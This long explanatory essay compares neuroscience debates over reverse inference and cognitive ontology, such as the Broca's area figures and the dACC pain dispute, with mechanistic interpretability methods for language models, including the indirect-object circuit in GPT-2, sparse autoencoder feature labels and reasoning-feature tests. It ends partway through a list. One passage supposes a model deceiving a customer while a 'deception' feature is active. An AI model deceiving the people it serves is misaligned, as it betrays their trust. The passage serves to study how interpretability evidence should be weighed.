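# What debates over reverse inference and cognitive ontology in neuroscience imply for neural network interpretability

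## What does it mean to say that a part of a brain or a network has a function?

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a part of the brain that a particular mental process is under way. Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how well such activity supports that conclusion. They have also argued over the names of the processes, such as "working memory", "attention" and "reading". These terms belong to a cognitive ontology, the set of mental processes or capacities that a science assumes to exist, and the relations among them. If the set is wrong, even a careful map from brain regions to its members will be wrong too.

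Both disputes bear on artificial neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that different parts of a network learn different steps of an algorithm, and says the field aims to describe what each part does. Researchers often report that a component "implements" a capability. A component is any part of a network to which someone assigns a function. A capability is something a system can do, described apart from any single test of it.

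Researchers can record every number inside a neural network and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interpretability and neuroscience nevertheless get stuck on the same problems.

### How brain imaging assigns a function

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow local neural activity with a delay of a few seconds. Much of the brain is active at any moment, so researchers can learn little from a scan of someone reading by itself. They therefore also scan the person during a control task and subtract that activity from the first scan. The result, called a contrast, compares activity under two conditions meant to differ in only one process. If a patch of cortex is more active in the first condition, researchers infer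 that it contributes to that process. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, point out that the subtraction relies on an assumption called pure insertion, that adding a processing step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged.

The "visual word form area" is a well-known product of this method. *The visual word form area* (Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues, 2000) gave the region its name. It lies on the underside of the brain, towards the back of the left hemisphere, in and around the groove that borders the fusiform gyrus.

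Chauhan, McCook and White (2024), in *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area*, show how researchers locate this area. Sixteen adults in a scanner viewed groups of images of words, pronounceable non-words, faces, limbs, and strings in a "false font", whose invented characters match real letters in features such as size and number of strokes. Participants pressed a button whenever the same image appeared twice in a row. The researchers then searched each person's brain for patches that responded more to text than to the other images. They found at least one such patch in the left hemisphere of all sixteen people.

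That procedure involves two choices. One is the operationalization, the choice of a task or measure to stand for a capability. Here the capability is reading, and the task is spotting repeats, which a person could do without reading anything. The other is the control, the condition that real words are compared with. *Beyond the Visual Word Form Area* lists non-words, consonant strings, checkerboards and false fonts among the controls that laboratories have used. Some laboratories compare words with only a fixation cross. Subtracting the response to a cross leaves in nearly all of the response to seeing a complicated shape, whereas subtracting the response to consonant strings also removes the response to letters. These studies use the same name even though they subtract different things.

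Chauhan and colleagues then measured the region's response to words, non-words and false-font strings, which participants ignored while watching a dot for a change of colour. Text raised the signal by 0.23% and false fonts by 0.14%, so the region is only partly selective for text. (Strictly, selectivity is how much more often a part is active when a given process is engaged than when it is not, but imaging studies usually report how much stronger the response is.) When participants had to decide whether each string was an English word, the response to text rose to 1.6 times its earlier level and the response to false fonts fell to 54% of its earlier level. The researchers conclude that the region has a built-in preference for familiar letter strings, which the brain's language network reshapes when the task requires it. Others describe the region as a visual area tuned to print, or as a place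 where the brain combines linguistic information from several senses.

All of this is forward inference, in which researchers start with a process they know or assume is engaged and infer the activity of a part. The experimenters set the task, so they knew, or thought they knew, what the participants were doing, and they asked what the region did. In reverse inference, researchers start with the activity of a part and infer which process was engaged. For example, a researcher might see the word form area become active during some other task and conclude that the participant was reading silently.

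The first kind of result does not license the second kind of conclusion. Poldrack and Yarkoni ask their reader to imagine a perfectly pure test of working memory that always activates the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobe. Such a test would show that working memory is enough to activate the region. It would leave open how many other processes also activate it. They write the reverse inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

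P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Forward inference supplies the first term on the right. The second, P(process), is the base rate, which is how often a process or state occurs before one considers any internal evidence. The same rule is often easier to use in terms of odds. The Bayes factor is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Here it equals the probability of the activity when the process is engaged, divided by its probability when the process is not. If a region is active almost regardless of what a person is doing, the factor is close to 1 and the activity provides almost no evidence about the process. One reason for a low factor is pluripotency, which means that one part serves many functions. The word form area may be pluripotent, since *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations*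 reports responses there to speech as well as print.

### The parts of a transformer, and the tools for studying them

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each position in the sequence has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Training fixes the network's weights. The network uses those weights to compute numbers called activations, which vary with the input.

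Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block made up of neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives every available position a weight (it "attends" most to the positions with the largest weights), then copies information from those positions into the current one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pair of weight matrices determines which positions a head attends to and another pair determines what it copies, so researchers can examine the two separately. Neurons work on one position at a time.

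Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several kinds of thing, so many researchers have turned to features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, usually spread across many neurons, that researchers treat as representing one thing. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary usually contains 16 to 128 times as many features as there are numbers in the list of activations being rewritten.

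The features in the dictionary come without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes one feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and weakly to other famous bridges.

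To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the network's activations. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a computation together.

The remaining tools alter the network. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average value, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. Steering adds or amplifies a direction in the activations to change the model's output. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions.

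### A claim of implementation from 2022

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name, here "Mary", at the end of a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called this task indirect object identification and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their account was then, to their knowledge, the most detailed one of how a language model carries out a whole behaviour. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time.

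The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, which averaged 3.56. This measure excludes the logits of all other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own run. The difference between these accuracy figures shows how much a score depends on the prompts and the scoring rule.

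Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implements this procedure. They found it by working backwards from the output with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but along one chosen route, such as the direct path from a given head to the output, they substituted that head's activity on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits shrank, the route had been carrying something the task needed.

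Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the output. Three of them pushed it towards the right name, and the researchers called these "name mover heads". At the end of the sentence, these heads put on average 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that these heads generally copy the names they attend to, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

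Four heads in earlier layers steer the name movers' attention to "Mary" instead of "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first one. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John".

The S-inhibition heads depend in turn on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position. Induction heads reach the same result in two steps. A previous token head records, at the word after the first "John", that this word follows that name, and an induction head at the second "John" finds the record.

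One experiment in the paper tested what information these detectors send. When the researchers patched in activity from sentences with the position information altered, the gap between the logits fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the figure was below 8%. So the detectors mainly send a location, something like "the fourth word", rather than the name "John".

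The other two classes fit the three-step procedure less well. Negative name mover heads make the model less likely to output the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. They were surprised to find backup name mover heads. When they ablated all three name movers to check for similar heads they had missed, the gap shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, began to do so.

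The researchers then tested the whole circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they fixed every head outside the circuit at its average activity over the sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the original gap. To test minimality, they looked for heads that contributed nothing, and found that each one accounted for at least 1% of the gap under some condition. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. A smaller circuit, with no backup or negative heads, was also about as faithful as the full circuit, so the researchers could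 not have determined which circuit was right from faithfulness alone.

Wang and colleagues also used the account to make the model fail. If the procedure discards repeated names, then repeating Mary should make it fail. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time when they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, compared with 0.4% of the time when the extra mention was of John. They concede that a person could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

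The researchers acknowledge that they did not study the feed-forward blocks, although the model could not do the task at all when they removed every such block after the first. They also omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Their first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, suggested that its behaviour was more complicated. According to Hu and colleagues, later studies of other circuits have found that the algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size even when different heads carry it out. That would favour the three-step description over the list of 26 heads.

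### Four claims of rising strength

"This part has that function" can mean at least four things:

1. The component is active during the behaviour.
2. The information can be read from it.
3. Changing it changes the behaviour.
4. It implements the capability, meaning that it carries out the steps by which the capability is exercised.

Imaging contrasts are evidence about activity, and so are lists of the neurons or features that respond most strongly to some kind of text. Chauhan and colleagues' result of 0.23% against 0.14% shows that the region responds more to text, but not what the rest of the brain does with that response. Zhang and colleagues note that a later layer of a network may cancel a strongly active feature.

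Probes, like the classifiers that neuroscientists train on brain scans, show whether information can be decoded. But the researcher's classifier may pick up information that the system itself never uses. Hu and colleagues give an example from each field. The category of an object a person is looking at can be decoded from many areas of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it. Language models, likewise, encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns of the same confusion between decodable and used information in recent work on models that reason in their activations instead of in written words.

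Showing that a component makes a difference requires interfering with it. Ablation, patching and steering do this in networks, and lesions and electrical stimulation do it in brains. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually clear case. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in a 38-year-old woman to find the source of her epilepsy. When a neurologist passed current between two contacts at the edge of her word form area, her accuracy at reading single words fell from 96.3% to 58%. She could still name pictures, read numbers and write to dictation. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. Stimulating 11 other contacts nearby did not impair her reading. However, this is one patient, and the effects extended beyond the stimulated site, as responses to words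 also dropped at 11 of the 32 other sites where the team had found them.

Showing that a component affects behaviour is not enough to show that it implements a particular operation. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (whether a component matters), causal role (what it contributes) and organization (how the roles depend on one another). To gather evidence about a role, researchers must first state the operation precisely enough to predict which changes will matter and which will not. The comparison between altered positions and altered names in GPT-2 small is such evidence, because a head that passed on names rather than positions would have given the opposite result.

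Hu and colleagues give an example of evidence about organization from mice preparing a movement. Silencing the relevant area in one half of the brain disturbed the preparatory activity, but it quickly recovered. When researchers silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Proposals differ on how much evidence of this sort is needed to support a claim of implementation.

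The list is ordered by how much each claim asserts, but a component that satisfies one claim may not satisfy those before it. Wang and colleagues avoided setting heads to zero partly because later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Removing such a head could disrupt the behaviour even if its output held no information about the names. Ablating the name movers did little harm, but this did not show that they were idle, because backup heads took over.

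Zhang and colleagues rank the methods on a single scale of causal strength. They count lists of strong activations as correlational, probes as weak, and ablation, patching and the search for circuits as strong. They even say that interventions give definitive evidence that a component drives the output. The scale is useful for deciding which experiment to run next, but it doesn't separate evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. Hu and colleagues' distinction between relevance and role is the better guide to what a result means.

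In a patient studied by Marchive and colleagues, one brain site responded more to words than to non-words, and its activity distinguished the names of animals from the names of cities. Applying current there impaired her reading. Yet neuroscientists still disagree about what the region computes, specifically whether it handles only letter combinations or recognises whole words.

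## Why is brain activity weak evidence for a particular mental process?

Imaging studies often turn up activity that nobody predicted. Researchers usually explain it by recalling which mental processes earlier studies had linked to the same place. In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, set out that reasoning in three steps:

1. In this study, area Z was active while people did a certain task.
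2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were, as far as anyone knew, using process X.
3. So people doing this task use process X.

In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), Poldrack and Anthony Wagner wrote favourably about treating activity in well-understood regions as a marker of particular processes. By 2006, Poldrack thought the practice had become an epidemic, and he criticised his own papers for it too.

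Sometimes a paper's main finding depends on inferring a mental process from the location of brain activity. In one study that Poldrack cites, people in a scanner could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Punishing them activated the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the researchers inferred that punishment felt rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

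The argument affirms the consequent: if people use process X, area Z is active; area Z is active; therefore people are using process X. It would be valid only if area Z were active when people used process X and at no other time. But an invalid deduction can still be reasonable evidence, as Poldrack showed with an example about the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. Seeing clouds doesn't prove that it is raining, but it raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.67. Clouds are good evidence because every rainy day is cloudy but only one dry day in eight is, which gives a Bayes factor of 8.

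Of the quantities in Bayes' rule, the three-step argument supplies only P(Z | X). It leaves out the base rate, P(X), and part of the denominator, which expands to:

P(Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)

The missing part is P(Z | not X), the chance of seeing the same activity when the process is not engaged.

### Putting numbers on Broca's area

To estimate those quantities for a real case, Poldrack chose the familiar inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

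| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. By a convention that Poldrack takes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

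How confident a researcher should be that language processing occurred depends on how likely it was before the scan. If it was as likely as not, the activity raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.69. But only 27% of the comparisons in BrainMap concerned language. Starting from that figure, the probability rises to 0.45, so inferring language processing whenever the area was active would be wrong more often than right. To be 90% sure after seeing the scan, a researcher would need to be about 80% sure beforehand. Researchers tend to use reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process in question, and in those cases the starting probability is likely to be low.

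A lack of activity is even less informative. The area was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, so finding no activity there lowers the probability of language only from 0.50 to 0.47.

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. Smaller regions were more selective, and the smallest gave moderate evidence. In one standard atlas, the part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so an inference from "Broca's area" as a whole probably rests on a Bayes factor of around 2. The estimate of 4.5 is also less certain, because a 4 mm cube has less than a hundredth of the volume of a 20 mm one and fewer reported activations will fall inside it.

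All these numbers come from a sample of published papers, and Poldrack left open how much the choice of entries biased them. The 27% reflects the share of language studies in the database, which has little to do with how often people use language. The Bayes factor avoids that problem because it compares the rate of activity in language studies with the rate in other studies. But the rate in other studies, which is its denominator, is an average over every other kind of task in the database. If BrainMap added several hundred studies of a non-language task that activates Broca's area, the factor would fall, although nothing about the brain would have changed. The database also sorted experiments under very broad headings, such as "attention" and "memory".

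Experimenters cannot make a region more selective, but they can find other reasons to expect the process. Poldrack cites a study in which Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. From differences in three brain regions, the researchers inferred that personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engaged more emotion than impersonal ones. They also found that people took longer to judge the act in a personal dilemma appropriate than to judge it inappropriate, while impersonal dilemmas showed the reverse pattern. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, as they argued, the response times are evidence of emotion in addition to the scans.

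### Asking a narrower question

Some readers took Poldrack's critique of reverse inference further than he intended. Replying to Hutzler, who defends reverse inference within a fixed task, Poldrack (2013) regretted that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" was spreading through peer reviews, and pointed out that he had never called the practice wholly fallacious.

Fixing the task changes every term in the calculation. If T stands for the task, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes:

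odds(X | Z, T) = [P(Z | X, T) / P(Z | not X, T)] × odds(X | T)

Suppose a brain region responds to reading, hand movements and pain. Across all experiments, its activity is poor evidence of reading. In a task where people lie still and look at strings of letters, hand movements and pain are unlikely, which leaves far fewer possible explanations for the activity. If the region were active on 60% of the occasions when people read the strings and 10% of the occasions when they did not, the Bayes factor for reading in that task would be 6, regardless of its value across the whole literature. The philosopher Klein goes further, arguing that researchers should attribute functions to regions only relative to a context.

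This reply seems right, and it is consistent with the 2006 analysis, in which the starting probability always depends on the task. But the two rates are hard to estimate. Someone must already have run the same task, or a very similar one, and have known by some means other than the scan when people used the process. Large databases contain few such cases. And if the task already makes the process nearly certain, the scan can add little.

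Another reply, from the philosopher Edouard Machery, drops the starting probability. On the likelihoodist view of evidence, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, however plausible either was to begin with. A researcher using this approach would ask whether the activity is more probable if people doing a task use process X or if they use a specific rival, Y, instead of asking only whether they use X.

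Comparing specific processes suits experiments meant to decide between two theories, and it replaces the vague "not X" with a definite alternative. It still requires knowing how often each process activates the region. If several processes activate it equally often, the activity is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Yarkoni (2015) imagines such a case for part of the prefrontal cortex in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*.

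The activity may favour X over Y by a ratio of ten to one even when both are improbable, or when a third process that nobody considered would explain it better. So the method can support "the data favour emotion over deliberation" but not "these people were feeling emotion". Papers that use reverse inference often make the second kind of claim.

### Patterns instead of places

The replies so far still assume that the evidence is activity at some location. *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2017) argues that many of the objections apply only to inferences from such evidence. It contrasts these with inferences from whole patterns of activity, which do not require strong assumptions about what any one location does.

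The method usually starts with a scan divided into small cubes called voxels. Researchers record the pattern across thousands of voxels while people do tasks whose nature is not in dispute, and label each pattern with its task. They then train a classifier, often a linear one, on the labeled patterns. A linear classifier gives each voxel a weight, adds up the weighted activity and chooses a label by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Finally, the researchers apply the classifier to patterns it was not trained on.

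Using this method, Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on activity in the visual cortex while people looked at stripes tilted one way or the other. Then they showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one of them. The classifier picked out the attended stripes nearly 80% of the time. Because the researchers had measured, in the same experiment, how activity differed between the two states they wanted to tell apart, they did not have to rely on other studies to know what the visual cortex does. Del Pinal and Nathan regard this as the method's main advantage over inference from location.

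Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, accepts that classifiers can be accurate but denies that they solve the problem. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which looks for activity that reliably indicates a process, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the activity indicate the process because the region's function is to carry it out. A blood test can reveal a disease by detecting a side effect, and brain activity might likewise reveal deception without being part of how people deceive.

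A classifier can use any difference in brain activity that improves its score, whether or not that difference reflects the mental process being studied. If people press different buttons in two tasks, activity in the motor cortex may tell the tasks apart, even when the researchers care only about the thinking that came before the press. So a classifier that separates two tasks does not show that they involve different cognitive processes of the kind in question.

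A classifier's weights also don't show where the information is. Weiskopf cites a constructed case in which the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a region with no information about the task as to the region that has it. This can happen if activity in region A is the signal plus some noise, A = s + n, and activity in region B is just half of that noise, B = n/2. Then A − 2B = s, so the classifier recovers the signal perfectly by giving B a weight of −2, even though B is useless on its own. Anyone who read the weights as a map of the process would conclude that B was the more important region.

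A classifier's weights can also be unstable. In one study, as researchers adjusted a setting that penalises complicated solutions, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, while the correlation between weight maps from repeated runs rose from 0 to 0.5. The most accurate classifiers were therefore the least informative about which regions mattered. Accuracy also does not show what causes what. Weiskopf (2021) notes in *What Decoding Can't Do* that classifiers work just as well when inferring a cause from its effect, as when researchers use brain activity to identify which picture a person has already seen.

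Classifiers can also run into the problem that different mental processes share brain regions. Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in part of the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. It was about 70% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to activity recorded while the same people did arithmetic, counting "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It was correct about 55% of the time, with 61% for addition and 49% for subtraction. If the result is sound, the same pattern can accompany a glance to the right, an addition or some operation common to both, and the classifier's output doesn't show which of these is the region's function.

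Weiskopf allows that Del Pinal and Nathan might not mind unstable weights and missing causes, because in places they describe their aim as finding out which processes a task engages, not how the brain implements them. Those problems matter less for that aim, but the button-press problem still matters because it casts doubt on whether a successful classifier has detected the intended process at all. In addition, *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) reports little evidence that classifiers trained on narrow sets of tasks still work with new laboratories, experimental designs or groups of people.

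Decoding still has many uses despite these limits. For example, a device that moves a cursor for a paralysed person only has to predict what the person intends. Weiskopf proposes that researchers interested in explanation should use decoding to find regions worth studying by other means, especially regions that different classifiers consistently pick out.

### One database, two conclusions

In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and others released Neurosynth, a tool meant to make reverse inference quantitative across the field. It automatically collects the brain coordinates that published fMRI studies report and the words those studies use often. For any location and term, it can estimate how much more often studies that use the term report activity there than other studies do, and how likely a study is to use the term if it reports activity there. By 2015 it covered more than 10,000 studies and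 3,000 terms.

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used it on a region that researchers had struggled for decades to explain. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, above the bundle of fibres that joins the two. Researchers had linked it to pain, emotion, working memory, the detection of conflict between responses, and salience, meaning how much something stands out. Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that this confusion came from relying on forward inference. They agreed that many processes activate the region, but said this does not establish which process its activity indicates.

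One study compared the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points along the middle of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). Pain was reliably associated with activity at seven of the points, conflict at one, and executive and salience at none. When the search covered all the psychological terms in the database, pain was still the top term at six of the eight points. The study concluded that the region is best described psychologically in terms of pain.

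Yarkoni, who had created the tool, rejected that conclusion within days, though he agreed that part of the region is preferentially associated with pain. He objected mainly to Lieberman and Eisenberger's use of Z-scores to rank terms. A Z-score measures how confident one can be that an association is not zero, rather than how large the association is. A drug trial with 3,000 people can produce a higher Z-score than a psychotherapy trial with 100, even if the psychotherapy works better.

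When Yarkoni ranked the terms by probability instead, "pain" dropped from first place at most points in the dACC. At one point, the top terms were "experiencing" at 86%, "pain" at 82% and "empathic" at 81%. At another, they were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned".

However, sample size cannot fully explain pain's lead, because "executive" did much worse even though the database held more studies for it (531, compared with 410 for "pain"). Lieberman and Eisenberger preferred Z-scores because a term that appears in only a few studies can reach a high probability by chance. This is a fair concern when ranking thousands of terms by probability, but a Z-score still doesn't measure selectivity.

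Neurosynth computes these percentages as if every term had a base rate of 50%, to stop common terms from swamping rare ones. Lieberman and Eisenberger knew this, and warned that 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance that the activity came from a study of pain. Yarkoni (2015) points out in *Still not selective* that only about 3.5% of the studies use the word "pain". A rise from 50% to 82% implies a Bayes factor of about 4.6. Applying the same factor to a base rate of 3.5% gives a probability of pain of about 14%.

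Yarkoni found that at most points in the dACC, the figure was no higher than 10%. The figures for "working memory" and "reward" were about the same as for pain. The figure for "motor", which appears in 18% of studies, was much higher throughout the region, although its Z-scores were mostly lower. Yarkoni does not claim that 3.5% is the true base rate of pain either. It reflects how often researchers write about pain, which may differ from how often people feel it. But a reverse inference needs some base rate, and here the choice of base rate affects the answer more than the brain data do.

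In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, then checked what the studies had been about. They took one of the points where the evidence for pain had been strong and found 647 studies in Neurosynth that reported activity within 8 mm of it. They classified the first 240 by hand from titles and abstracts. Only 12% were studies of pain, while half concerned cognition and 20% social or emotional processes. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) reports figures for particular topics, with 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language.

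The 12% figure is a good reason not to infer pain from activity in the dACC. It is a weaker reason to deny that the region responds more often to pain than to other things, because studies of pain are rare. If they actually make up about 3.5% of the database, then 12% is more than three times what one would expect by chance, though the comparison is rough because one figure comes from counting words and the other from reading abstracts. The database supports the conclusion that pain is several times more likely when the dACC is active, but still improbable.

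The two sides disagreed partly about the meaning of "selective". Lieberman and Eisenberger replied on Lieberman's blog that they had meant only that pain was a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest. Yarkoni objected that this lets researchers choose which alternatives to compare with pain. Fear, reward and control of the heart and other organs also have clear associations with the dACC, and by the same method someone could leave out pain and conclude that the region was selective for fear. He proposed calling a region selective only if it has a strong association with one function and a negligible association with all the readily available alternatives, including the main ones in the literature. Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that fear belongs with pain in a family of distress-related processes. That may be true, but it supports a claim about distress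 rather than the claim about pain in their title.

Neurosynth cannot settle what the dACC does. Its counts depend on how authors use words and name brain areas, and Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge that researchers are more likely to report activity where they expect to find it. Wager and colleagues point to recordings from individual neurons, which show that only a small minority in the dACC respond to pain. They also doubt that any one- or two-word label could describe some 550 million neurons. Lieberman and Eisenberger may have been right, though, that some of the confusion is anatomical. When experimenters induced pain, conflict and prediction errors in the same volunteers, the effects of conflict and error appeared higher up than those of pain. *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the evidence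 for a single function behind the region's many roles as limited.

In 2003 Eisenberger and Lieberman reported activity in what they called the dACC when people were left out of a game, and inferred that social rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. Yarkoni looked up the study's coordinates in Neurosynth and found that they fall in the neighbouring supplementary motor area (SMA), where the leading terms are "SMA" and "motor" and pain has no significant association. Lieberman and Eisenberger cite a later analysis of 33 studies of rejection, in which the most reliable response does fall in the dACC, at a point where "pain" is the strongest term. But according to Wager and colleagues, physical pain and rejection have separable representations within the dACC, so activity in the same region need not mean the same process.

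## Are feature labels and probes in neural networks open to the same objection?

Suppose a feature labeled "deception" becomes active while a language model is answering a customer's question. Concluding that the model is deceiving the customer is a reverse inference, with the same three steps that Poldrack found in imaging papers: the feature is active now, it was active before on material about deception, so the model is deceiving the customer. Concluding that a model is reasoning because a "reasoning" feature is active has the same form.

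The second step is weaker here than in imaging. The volunteers in earlier scans at least performed a task meant to engage the process, whereas a feature's label usually comes from text that the network merely read. A "deception" feature may respond to a novel about a swindler, a news story about fraud or a user who is lying, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone in any of these cases.

### How features get their labels

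*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces automated labelling to a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues. They had GPT-4 describe each neuron of GPT-2 XL from the passages that activated it most strongly. To grade a description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a passage, then correlated the predictions with the real values. Only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers have since applied the method to features.

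Suppose a feature is active on 100,000 tokens of a large text sample. The labelling model is shown the 15 strongest cases, all of them about watermelons. The label "watermelon" fits those 15, but nobody has checked the other 99,985, where the feature is less active and the topic may differ, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The rate of misses is also unknown, because nobody has looked for passages about watermelons where the feature is inactive. Calculating a Bayes factor for the label requires both rates.

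Grading a label on new passages helps only if the passages are hard enough. If the comparison passages are recipes, the label "legal language" will pass even if the feature responds only to the word "shall". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that comparison sentences similar to the feature's examples expose this error better.

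Some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, and looked for the feature that best separated the two answers. They scored features by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One feature picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

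Another feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it seems to respond mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT passages ended more often in a full stop and human passages in a space. Like a contrast in brain imaging, the test compared two conditions, and these differed in more than the property the researchers were studying.

### Testing "reasoning" features

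Researchers have used contrasts of this kind to look for features that represent reasoning. They compare text in which a model works through a problem step by step with text without such steps, and treat the features that differ most as reasoning features. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen this way in 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. The six models had openly available weights and 2 to 12 billion parameters.

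Ma and colleagues compared two collections of reasoning text, one of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of step-by-step answers to general questions, with ordinary web text as the control. They drew 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into 64-token chunks and recorded each feature's highest activation in each chunk. For each feature, they then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its average on reasoning text and on web text, divided by the typical spread within the two groups. The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates.

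A genuine reasoning feature, by their definition, has to meet three criteria:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
2. It does not become active on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

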